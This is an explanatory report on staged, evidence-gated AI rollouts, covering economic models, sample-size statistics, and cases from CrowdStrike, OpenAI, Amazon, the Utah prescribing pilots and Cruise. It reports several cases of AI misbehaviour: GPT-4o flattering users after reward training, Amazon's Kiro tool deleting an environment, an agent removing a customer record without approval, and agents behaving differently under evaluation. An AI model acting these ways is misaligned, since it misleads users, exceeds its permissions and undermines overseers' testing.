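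Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge itself and had only its own information. That level becomes the cap for the period:

ℓ_t ≤ cap_t

Here ℓ_t is the firm's level of use in period t. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without paying a tax, but may not exceed it. In the next period the regulator sets a new cap based on what people have learned. The cap never falls, because nobody can undo earlier use.

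A regulator of benefit systems might first cap AI use at 1,000 claims a day. After three months, it would raise the cap to 5,000 if audits and appeals had gone well, and otherwise keep it at 1,000. A speed limit is not adaptive if it lets use grow by 10% a month regardless of results.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy robust if its worst case for society is the least bad among all possible policies. They use this standard because the regulator does not know how the firm learns. Their first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is robust, whether or not the regulator knows the firm's preferences.

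The proof starts with the case where the firm knows no more than the regulator. No policy can then do better for society than the regulator running the technology itself, so that is the most any policy can guarantee. The harder step is showing that the speed limit always does at least as well. If the firm goes right up to the cap, it does exactly what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open. Since the firm cares less about harm than society does, any danger that makes it hold back is reason enough for society to want the same.

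The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy for the remaining periods would do at least as well for society against every possible kind of firm and better against some. A threat to ban a technology forever after one fault would probably fail this test. Once many people relied on the technology, the regulator would prefer to back down, and a firm that foresaw this would ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust to the firm's learning and preferences. Other robust policies impose the same cap but add payments that push the firm towards it. Without those payments the firm would sometimes stop earlier, which would be better for society, so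 the regulator would later want to remove them.

The cap is not robust to the regulator's own mistakes. It depends on how likely the regulator thinks harm is and how it values the benefits, so the cap will be set at the wrong level if the regulator is badly wrong about either. The theorems also assume that the firm is the reckless party. A hospital that fears lawsuits may be more cautious than society would like, and a cap would not make it adopt AI faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call for a pause on AI experiments was, in hindsight, premature.

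In an extension of the model, slower adoption also allows time to make the technology safer. A bad technology can become good as engineers fix it or governments build institutions to handle it, and this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, at larger scale. For example, a benefits agency can set up a working appeals process more easily at 1,000 claims a day than at 100,000. Both theorems still hold, with the cap adjusted for this extra value of waiting.

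The extension works only if people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario about AI developers. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Even if a developer put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17 months to make its final model safe enough. Nobody has measured how productive safety research really is, and if it were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

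### Matching the models to real uses

The same organisation can face all three situations with different AI tools. A sepsis model is close to Gans's reversible case with lab learning. A hospital can test it on past patients within days and switch it off if it fails, so the models give no reason for a long rollout, and the hospital should run the test and decide. An AI system that recommends refusing benefits is harder to judge on old cases alone, because some harms appear only after claimants appeal. While the agency still has its caseworkers, a pilot that lasts longer than an appeal is a better way to learn than waiting or full use.

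Generative AI in schools fits both unfavourable assumptions, because its main effects appear only when it is widely used and teachers may find it hard to stop using it. Gans's model implies that partial use is best here, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's implies a cap that rises as evidence accumulates. The decades of near-zero adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would make sense only if researchers could discover the harm without using AI in those schools, for instance by studying other countries.

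All three models take the reversibility of adoption as given, but in practice it changes as people use AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who lose their skills as they rely on AI and copy what works for others. When the benefit of AI changes slowly, adoption takes off at a benefit of about 0.95 on the model's scale, but people return to working without AI only after the benefit falls to about 0.36. Between those values, use depends on history, so a group that has already adopted AI keeps using it at a benefit too low for it to have started.

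A benefits agency that uses AI in one office can stop using it, but may not be able to after five years of using it in every office. This strengthens the case for limiting growth early, since slow growth keeps adoption reversible as well as limiting the damage. An agency could adopt AI at full speed and still get some of this protection by paying caseworkers to keep deciding a share of claims by hand.

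Some firms may adopt AI slowly even if no rule requires it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait for better technology. Faster progress can favour waiting or piloting, because a system installed today may get only some of the later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting when what the firm learns about using AI is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm, and the analysis covers a firm's own profits, not harm to others. The model supports caution only when a system is expensive to replace, so an agency that can switch language models through a settings page has little reason to wait on these grounds.

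### Rivals outside the rule

None of the three main models includes a competitor exempt from the rule. Acemoglu and Lensman model one representative firm per sector, Gans models a single planner, and Koh and Sanguanmoo model one firm facing one regulator. In each model, AI use that the rule prevents does not move elsewhere. If a bank's AI adoption is limited but its customers can move to an exempt lender, the limit prevents less harm than the models predict, and those customers may end up with weaker safeguards.

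Competition can also speed up or slow down firms' adoption. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early when the first to market gains an advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiment instead of running their own. Gans notes a similar problem among governments. When countries can learn from each other's adoption, each has less reason to go first, and the world ends up with too little experience to learn from.

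The clearest estimates of what happens when only one party slows down concern the development of AI, not its adoption. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule chosen in their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the others slow part of the way, and the risk of catastrophe falls much less than it would under the common rule.

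Those figures do not apply directly to banks or hospitals. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one laboratory ruins every laboratory, whereas a bank's faulty loan system mostly harms its own applicants. A bank that slows down therefore protects its applicants whatever its competitors do, unless those applicants go to a competitor.

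## How staged rollouts work inside an organisation

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator raises the cap on use only when the evidence supports it. An organisation can apply the same rule to itself through a staged rollout. Its managers have to choose the stages, the number of cases in each, and the results that would make them stop.

### The stages and their gates

The table gives a possible plan for a benefits agency that receives 1,000 claims a day.

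| Stage | What enters | What staff measure | Who decides on the next step | What triggers a stop or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline testing | Closed claims with known outcomes | Errors, by type and by group of claimant | Head of quality control | More errors than caseworkers make, overall or in any group |
| Silent running | Copies of live claims; nobody acts on the output | Disagreements with caseworkers, and who was right | Head of quality control | A serious kind of error that offline tests missed |
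| Small pilot | About 20 live claims a day; a caseworker decides each one | Errors that caseworkers catch and miss | Operations manager and head of quality control | A seriously wrong decision that reaches a claimant |
| Limited share | 200 randomly chosen claims a day, plus 200 manual ones for comparison | Error rates in both groups; appeals | Agency head, after an independent review | A higher error rate than in the manual group |
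| Wider groups | All claims at one office, then at several | The same for each office, plus the appeals backlog | Agency head and an outside auditor | A rise in errors at any office, or repairs that fall behind |
| General use | All claims except a random sample that caseworkers still decide | Error rate compared with that sample | Agency head, at fixed intervals | The same limits; a new model goes back to an earlier stage |

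Offline testing on past claims cannot harm claimants, and staff can choose the mix of claims. They can include thousands from people with irregular working hours, a number that might take months to collect in a pilot. But some of the original decisions were wrong, and a system that repeats a caseworker's mistake will be marked correct. Reviewers therefore need to decide a sample of the test claims again.

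In silent running, the AI assesses live claims alongside the existing process, but nobody acts on its recommendations. This tests the AI on current data, and reviewers can compare its error rate with the caseworkers' by rechecking only the claims on which the two disagree. When the AI and a caseworker agree on whether to grant a claim, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims do not affect the difference between their error rates. If caseworkers are wrong on 2% of claims and the AI on 3%, and the mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 5%, so reviewers would need to recheck about 190 of 3,800 claims. Caseworkers must not see the AI's answer before they decide, so silent running does not test how seeing it would affect their decisions.

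In a small pilot, the quality team can mix in old claims with known errors and count how many wrong recommendations the caseworkers sign. Pilots need a firm upper limit on size, particularly where they receive lighter oversight, as some do under US federal rules.

When the AI handles a limited share of live claims, software should select those claims at random. If a manager selects them, they may differ from the rest in ways that have nothing to do with the AI. Extending the AI to whole offices then tests for effects that depend on location or volume, such as those of serving different kinds of claimants or having too few staff to handle appeals.

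The person who decides whether a rollout moves to its next stage should not be someone whose budget depends on it doing so. In the Robodebt scheme, a general manager kept a brief on the troubled pilot from reaching the head of the department. A sensible rule is that any caseworker may pause the system, but only the person who approves each stage may restart it.

Managers should also write down the stopping rule before a stage begins. For example, the agency might pause if reviewers find 12 or more errors in a day's 200 AI claims. If the agency works five days a week and the true error rate is 2%, chance alone would trigger a pause about once every five years. At a 10% error rate, the rule would be triggered nearly every day. It would be much slower to catch a small rise, taking about 54 working days, or nearly eleven weeks, on average at 3%.

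### How many cases a stage needs

To detect a small rise, the agency has to compare totals over a longer period. Statisticians call the two groups in such a comparison arms. If caseworkers make errors at rate p₁ and the agency wants to detect an AI error rate of p₂, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 claims in each arm. At 200 claims a day per arm, that takes 19 days.

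With 3,800 claims in each group, the agency would expect about 76 errors by caseworkers and 114 by the AI. A gap of about 27 errors or more would be statistically significant.

| AI error rate to detect, if caseworkers' is 2% | Claims in each arm | Days at 200 a day | Extra errors in the AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 13,800 | 69 | 69 |
| 3% | 3,800 | 19 | 38 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 6 | 23 |
| 5% | 590 | 3 | 18 |

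Smaller rises in the error rate take longer to detect, so more claimants suffer errors before the agency can be confident that the rise is real. Managers therefore have to decide the smallest rise they would refuse to accept, and make the stage large enough to detect it.

These figures assume that reviewers find every error promptly. If errors appear only through appeals that take 90 days, the agency has to wait until about day 109 to count them. The agency also needs the same number of claims from each group it wants to check separately. If one claimant in ten works irregular hours, only 20 such claims a day enter each arm, and detecting the same rise among them takes 190 days.

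At 80% power, a system with a 3% error rate has a one-in-five chance of passing the test. Raising the power to 90% requires about 5,100 claims in each arm, or 26 days. The agency can instead repeat the test at the next stage, which cuts the chance of passing both tests to about 4%, but by then many more claimants will have been exposed to the system.

Small trials are especially easy to misread. With 500 claims in each arm, the agency would detect the rise to 3% only about 17% of the time. If managers expand whenever they find no significant difference, they will nearly always expand after a trial that is too small.

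The agency can reverse the burden of proof by expanding only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise in the error rate lies below one percentage point. With 3,800 claims in each arm, a system as accurate as the caseworkers would pass this test about 88% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate would pass 2.5% of the time. With only 500 claims in each arm, even the equally accurate system would usually fail, so managers would no longer gain by keeping the trial small.

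### Why pilots mislead

A large enough pilot can still give the wrong answer if conditions in it are better than they will be later, often because the participants are volunteers. Caseworkers who ask to try a new system tend to be curious about it and patient with its faults, and they may catch mistakes that their colleagues would approve. In an analysis of when firms should deploy AI, Tewari argues that the advice to start small is incomplete unless what an organisation learns transfers to the full-scale system. If six enthusiasts learn to spot bad recommendations, the agency has gained little until it can teach the other caseworkers to do the same.

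A pilot can also understate a system's error rate if it handles mostly easy cases. Suppose that 80% of claims are simple, with an AI error rate of 1%, and 20% are complicated, with an error rate of 11%. The overall rate is 3%. A pilot that accepts only complete, digital files may include only simple claims and therefore have an error rate of 1%. The AI then appears to make errors half as often as caseworkers whose 2% error rate covers all kinds of claims.

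Pilots also tend to have more supervision than ordinary work. If an agency's AI is wrong on 6% of claims and caseworkers catch two thirds of the mistakes, 2% of claimants receive a wrong decision. After the rollout, each caseworker may have five times as many claims to check and catch only a third of the mistakes. The share of wrong decisions then doubles to 4%, even though the software is the same. To avoid this, the agency should run at least part of the pilot with the workload it plans for general use.

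A manager who checks a pilot's results often, and expands as soon as they look good, is more likely to approve a bad system. Suppose again that the AI is wrong on 3% of claims and caseworkers on 2%, with 200 claims a day in each arm. A manager who compares the running totals every evening, and expands the first time the AI has made no more errors than the caseworkers, will approve the worse system in about 43% of pilots. If the manager waits until day 19 and applies the same test once, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Stopping early because of harm is less risky, since a false alarm only delays the rollout.

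The supplier may also change the model during the pilot. If that happens after day 10 of a 19-day stage, only nine days of results describe the system that the agency will use, and the statistical power falls from 80% to just under 50%. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports advice from technology executives to test again after such changes. An agency can only retest if it knows the model has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice and, where possible, let the agency keep the old version until the new one has passed.

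Testing AI agents poses a problem that testing ordinary software does not. According to guidance from the US, Australian and allied cyber agencies, agents based on language models may behave differently during an evaluation. If they do, a good result is weaker evidence of how they will behave later, however many cases the test contains. Running an agent silently on ordinary live work may help, because that work looks less like a test.

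### An update that skipped the stages

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The update contained rules for spotting suspicious behaviour and was not an AI model, but suppliers can deliver changes to AI systems in much the same way.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in a type of rule that the company introduced in February. The definition of the rule had 21 input fields, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20. Every rule used in testing, and the first several sent to customers, accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. One of two new rules released on July 19 required a specific value in that field. The software looked for a 21st input, read past the end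 of its data and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike's months of successful use provided no evidence about this fault, because no earlier rule had used the faulty field. The 12 automated test cases did not test that field either. A separate program for checking new rules also missed the fault, because it assumed that the software would supply all 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages. According to its preliminary review, new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages and went out by a separate route intended for responding quickly to new threats.

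Speed matters for security software because customers may be attacked while they wait for protection. But a staged rollout need not have taken long in this case. Affected computers crashed as soon as Windows triggered the faulty rule, so a trial on 1,000 machines, about 0.01% of the number that crashed, would probably have revealed the problem almost at once. Undoing the damage took much longer, and CrowdStrike could not report that about 99% of its Windows software was back online until July 29.

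CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first (canary testing), then to successively larger groups (rings). After each step it waits and collects data from the machines, and it rolls the rules back if problems appear. Customers can also decide where and when to install new rules. A benefits agency could likewise put changes to settings, instructions and reference data through its gates, as well as new software. People tend to exempt such changes because they look minor.

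### When the gate measures the wrong thing

OpenAI checked its GPT-4o update in stages before releasing it, but withdrew it in April 2025 because the model flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding, expert testers spend time with the model, and safety evaluations look for dangerous behaviour. Finally, a small share of users tries the new version in an A/B test.

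Not all of these checks could stop a release. The safety evaluations that could do so mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred, and patterns of use. OpenAI had also added the thumbs ratings to the model's training as a reward. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because the test partly measured something the model had been trained to maximise, a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass, however many users took part.

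OpenAI also suspects that several changes together tipped the model towards flattery. It had tested each one separately and found it beneficial, but separate tests could not have revealed their combined effect.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so an organisation that relied on ChatGPT had no reason to retest it that week. The company has since promised to announce even small updates and to test for flattery before release. It also said it might add an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. Because those users would be volunteers, the trial would be a weaker guide to what typical users will experience, but this matters less if OpenAI asks them to look for faults.

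A benefits agency could repeat OpenAI's mistake by judging a pilot on speed and on how often caseworkers accept the AI's recommendations. A system that gives persuasive reasons for wrongful refusals would score well on both. The agency therefore needs at least one measure that does not depend on whether people like the output, such as having reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions without knowing which involved AI.

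### Firms that slowed down after faults

Amazon is the best-known firm reported to have slowed its own use of AI after faults, though it disputes much of the reporting. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

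Amazon blamed an engineer's error in setting access permissions, which it said could have happened with any tool. It described the interruption as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions. It then required peer review for access to live systems. Even on Amazon's account, a person or a tool had more authority than it should have had, and the company responded by limiting such authority.

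The dispute grew in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in one outage and 6.3 million in another. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the Financial Times' claim that junior and mid-level engineers would now need senior colleagues to approve AI-assisted changes to code. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement.

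The two sides also disagree about the cause. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied that none of the incidents under review involved code written by AI, and that AI tools played a part in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the mistake spread further than they should have.

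Internal Amazon documents describe a broader slowdown that applies whether people or AI wrote the code. For 90 days, engineers would need extra approvals, fuller documentation and automated checks to change any of about 335 critical retail systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction". This may resolve part of the dispute, since Amazon could have tightened approval for all critical changes without a special rule for AI.

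A limit on all critical changes is harder to avoid than one on AI-assisted work alone, because engineers can't get around it by not mentioning that they used AI, but it also slows ordinary repairs. The reports appeared as the 90 days began, too early to show whether outages fell. A fair test would also have to compare the number of code changes, since fewer changes would probably mean fewer outages even if reviewers caught no errors.

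Other firms are restricting the autonomy of their AI agents for fear that they will go rogue, according to Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026). Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) describes an international survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back an AI agent that dealt with customers. This suggests that firms can often reverse adoption. The figure does not show whether they had expanded too quickly, because it counts a rollback the same whether ten customers had complained or ten thousand.

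### Official guidance on introducing AI agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most detailed official advice on introducing agents in steps. The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, wrote it with counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced it on May 1.

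The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler options first, such as abolishing a pointless process instead of automating it. Organisations should then gradually give an agent more access and independence, and keep evaluating it to decide when to expand its role or reduce its autonomy.

Unlike the steps in the benefits agency's plan, the steps in this guidance increase the agent's authority as well as its volume of work. An agent that handles benefit claims might only read files at first, then draft letters for a caseworker to send, and later send routine reminders by itself. The agencies want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and they recommend sorting actions by likely impact and by how easily staff can undo them. A refusal that stops someone's rent money would need a caseworker's approval even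 if the agent had handled reminders well.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a case that shows why reversibility matters. An agent working on a user's request removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval, and could not undo it. Requiring approval for changes to other people's records might have prevented this, but a limit of ten actions a day would not have.

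An agent's influence can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. In a hypothetical example from the guidance, an organisation gives an agent broad access to approve purchases and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually start relying on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. A cap on the number of purchases would not account for this growth in influence. Organisations would also have to track which other systems depend on the agent, and review its permissions at every gate.

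The directorate has since repeated the advice for agents in cyber defence. It wants agents to gain autonomy only as confidence and safeguards mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggests ways to interrupt or stop an agent while it is working.

None of this advice specifies how many cases a stage needs or what error rate should stop a rollout. The agencies concede that current methods for evaluating agents vary between scenarios and capture only part of real conditions, which can make reliable validation nearly impossible. An organisation could therefore follow every step and still move an agent to the next stage on weak evidence. Until the tests improve, restricting agents to low-risk tasks may protect people more than the gradual steps do. But the guidance is not binding, and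 organisations hoping to save money with agents have more reason to ignore this restriction than any other part of it.

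## Laws that let use grow only in steps

An organisation that sets its own stage gates can drop them when a backlog builds up. A legislature can prevent this by banning an activity in general, then allowing a little of it and more as evidence comes in. Utah does this for AI that prescribes medicine, and California does it for driverless cars. The European Union's AI Act instead sets conditions for starting a high-risk use but doesn't limit how much that use grows afterwards.

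### Utah's prescribing pilots

Prescribing medicine in Utah requires a professional licence, which software cannot hold. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement relaxing such a rule for one company's product if the licensing authority also signs. Utah calls this a regulatory sandbox, meaning a supervised trial of the kind Guerreiro and colleagues modelled. The company follows a safety protocol, and in return the authority does not enforce the licensing rule against it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts at most 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time.

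Nolla Health began its pilot on October 5, 2026. Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription and upload photos of their face, and the AI recommends a treatment, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and only for mild to moderate acne. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. The state calls these rules hard stops.

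*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL reports about 500 patients in the second stage alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter scheme, in which two independent physicians approve each prescription at first. Nolla can apply for the next stage only if physicians and the AI have agreed at least 95% of the time, with no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions every month.

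Three other companies, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, run pilots in which AI may only renew prescriptions a clinician has already written. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 common medicines. A later agreement lets Legion Health renew certain psychiatric medicines.

| Pilot | Physicians check every case before issue | Physicians check every case afterwards | Later checks | Requirement for moving up |
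|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | 5–10% a month | Benchmarks without pass marks |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to about the 500th | Weekly or monthly sample | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

Nolla's pass mark is lower than Legion's, even though starting a treatment carries more responsibility than renewing one. This may be justified, because two dermatologists can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, while a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision.

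### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

By the rule of three, if no failures occur in 100 cases, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. With 500 cases, that limit falls to 0.6%. The last column below gives the chance that a fault affecting one patient in 1,000 appears at least once.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault at least once |
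|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

The first stage can show that a system often makes bad choices, but it will probably miss a rare fault. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests cannot show how patients photograph themselves at home or answer questions about their health.

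There is even less evidence on hard stops, because only patients who should trigger one can test them. If five of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise excluded, and the AI stops all five, the true rate of missed stops could still be as high as 45%. If it stops all 25 such patients among 500, the rate could still be as high as about 11%.

An AI can also meet a 95% agreement requirement by luck. If physicians would disagree with it on 7% of cases in the long run, it would still pass about 29% of the time over 100 cases, but only about 5% of the time over 500, so it matters which number of cases the state applies. Legion's two gates are more demanding. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing the first and almost no chance of passing the second.

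All these gates measure agreement with physicians, not what happens to patients. Acne treatments often take weeks to work, so a stage that ends after a set number of patients may finish before the results are known. Nolla's weekly follow-ups could provide evidence of those results if the state made moving to the next stage depend on them.

The gates also protect patients less as use grows. The stages limit how many prescriptions can skip a physician's review, but the last stage has no cap on patients. If physicians check 10% of prescriptions in that stage, about 30,000 must be issued before they can be 95% sure of having reviewed one with a 1-in-1,000 fault. By then the fault will have affected about 30 people. That may be acceptable for a skin cream. The short list of treatments probably protects Nolla's patients more than the number of reviews does, much as limiting AI agents to low-risk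 tasks protects an organisation that is introducing them.

### Results from the first pilot, and ways back

Utah has published some early results from Doctronic's pilot, the older of the two. About three months after launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most of those measurements for later stages.

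Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, since no system can be expected to agree with physicians more than they agree among themselves. But physicians may be more likely to accept a recommendation they are reviewing than to reach the same decision on their own, so the comparison could make the AI look better than it is.

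In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state kept the pilot running and said in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that it looked forward to involving the Board more in vetting and oversight.

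The state later tightened the requirements for moving past the first stage. Under the original terms, all 192 medicines could have advanced together after 250 patients, an average of 1.3 patients per medicine. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If the groups match the nine classes in Doctronic's list, physicians must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can advance. The state also removed two medicines, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

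Review in the second stage may have become looser. The original protocol had physicians review all of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. With a sample that size, it could take about 1,000 cases to catch a fault that a full review would catch after 100.

On paper, use can be scaled back quickly. A company must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops issuing prescriptions on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The state can also end an agreement at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which sets Nolla's terms, bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its contracts with patients.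 Injured patients can therefore still sue, which gives Nolla a reason to be careful even where the gates are weak.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, another for testing them without one, and a third for deploying them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

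When the robotaxi company Cruise was expanding, the rules let a company move to the next stage mainly by making its own certifications. To test without a driver, it had to certify that it had tested the cars under controlled conditions resembling the roads they would use. It also needed a remote link to each car and a plan for interacting with the police. To deploy the cars, it had to certify that it was satisfied, based on its own test results, that they were safe. The DMV could question the application, but the rules set no maximum crash rate.

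California regulators widened Cruise's permits in steps. In 2021 the DMV let it deploy cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. In 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides, initially with up to 30 cars. On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed paid rides throughout the city at all hours, although the fire chief objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

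On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately and with no set end date. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first step.

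The DMV took 22 days to suspend the permit, partly because Cruise held the evidence. The DMV said that Cruise first showed it footage that ended before the dragging. It said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the full video from the start. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. The DMV's power to suspend a permit immediately was of little use until the agency knew what had happened.

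In April 2025 the DMV published draft rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles at each step for ordinary cars. Driving that far without a crash would show only that a car's crash rate is below about 6,000 per 100 million miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a car about 30 times as crash-prone as a person could still produce a clean record. The draft also proposed milder penalties than suspension, such as restrictions on fleet size, speed or location, which would let the DMV respond to early signs of trouble without shutting a company down.

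### The federal cap on exempted vehicles

A separate federal limit applies to vehicles that do not meet national safety standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel or pedals. A manufacturer can seek an exemption by showing that its design is about as safe as the standards require. The exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. Driverless cars that keep conventional controls and meet the standards do not count toward this cap.

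The cap is easy to check, because regulators only have to count vehicles, but it does not rise as evidence of safety builds up. If 2,500 vehicles each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 125 million miles. A year without a death would put the fatality rate below 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the rate for human drivers. Even with that evidence, the manufacturer would need Congress to change the law to make more than 2,500 a year.

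Congress has tried several times to raise the cap. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2017 would have raised it to 25,000, then 50,000, then 100,000 over three years, but the Senate never passed it. In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a bill with a cap of 90,000. At that level, by the same calculation, the fleet would drive 4.5 billion miles a year, and an undiscovered fatal fault would kill 36 times as many people in a given period as it would under the present cap. The 2017 bill would have raised the cap on set dates, whether or not the first 25,000 vehicles had proved safe. A better bill would tie each increase to the safety record of the vehicles already on the road.

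### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A benefits agency in an EU country would therefore fall under it. Most of the work comes before first use. The supplier must manage risks, test the system's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The system must then be assessed for conformity with the Act, which the supplier does itself for most of the listed uses.

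The Act also places duties on organisations that use such a system, which it calls deployers. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint trained people to oversee it. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. Public bodies, and some private firms such as lenders and insurers, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they first use such a system.

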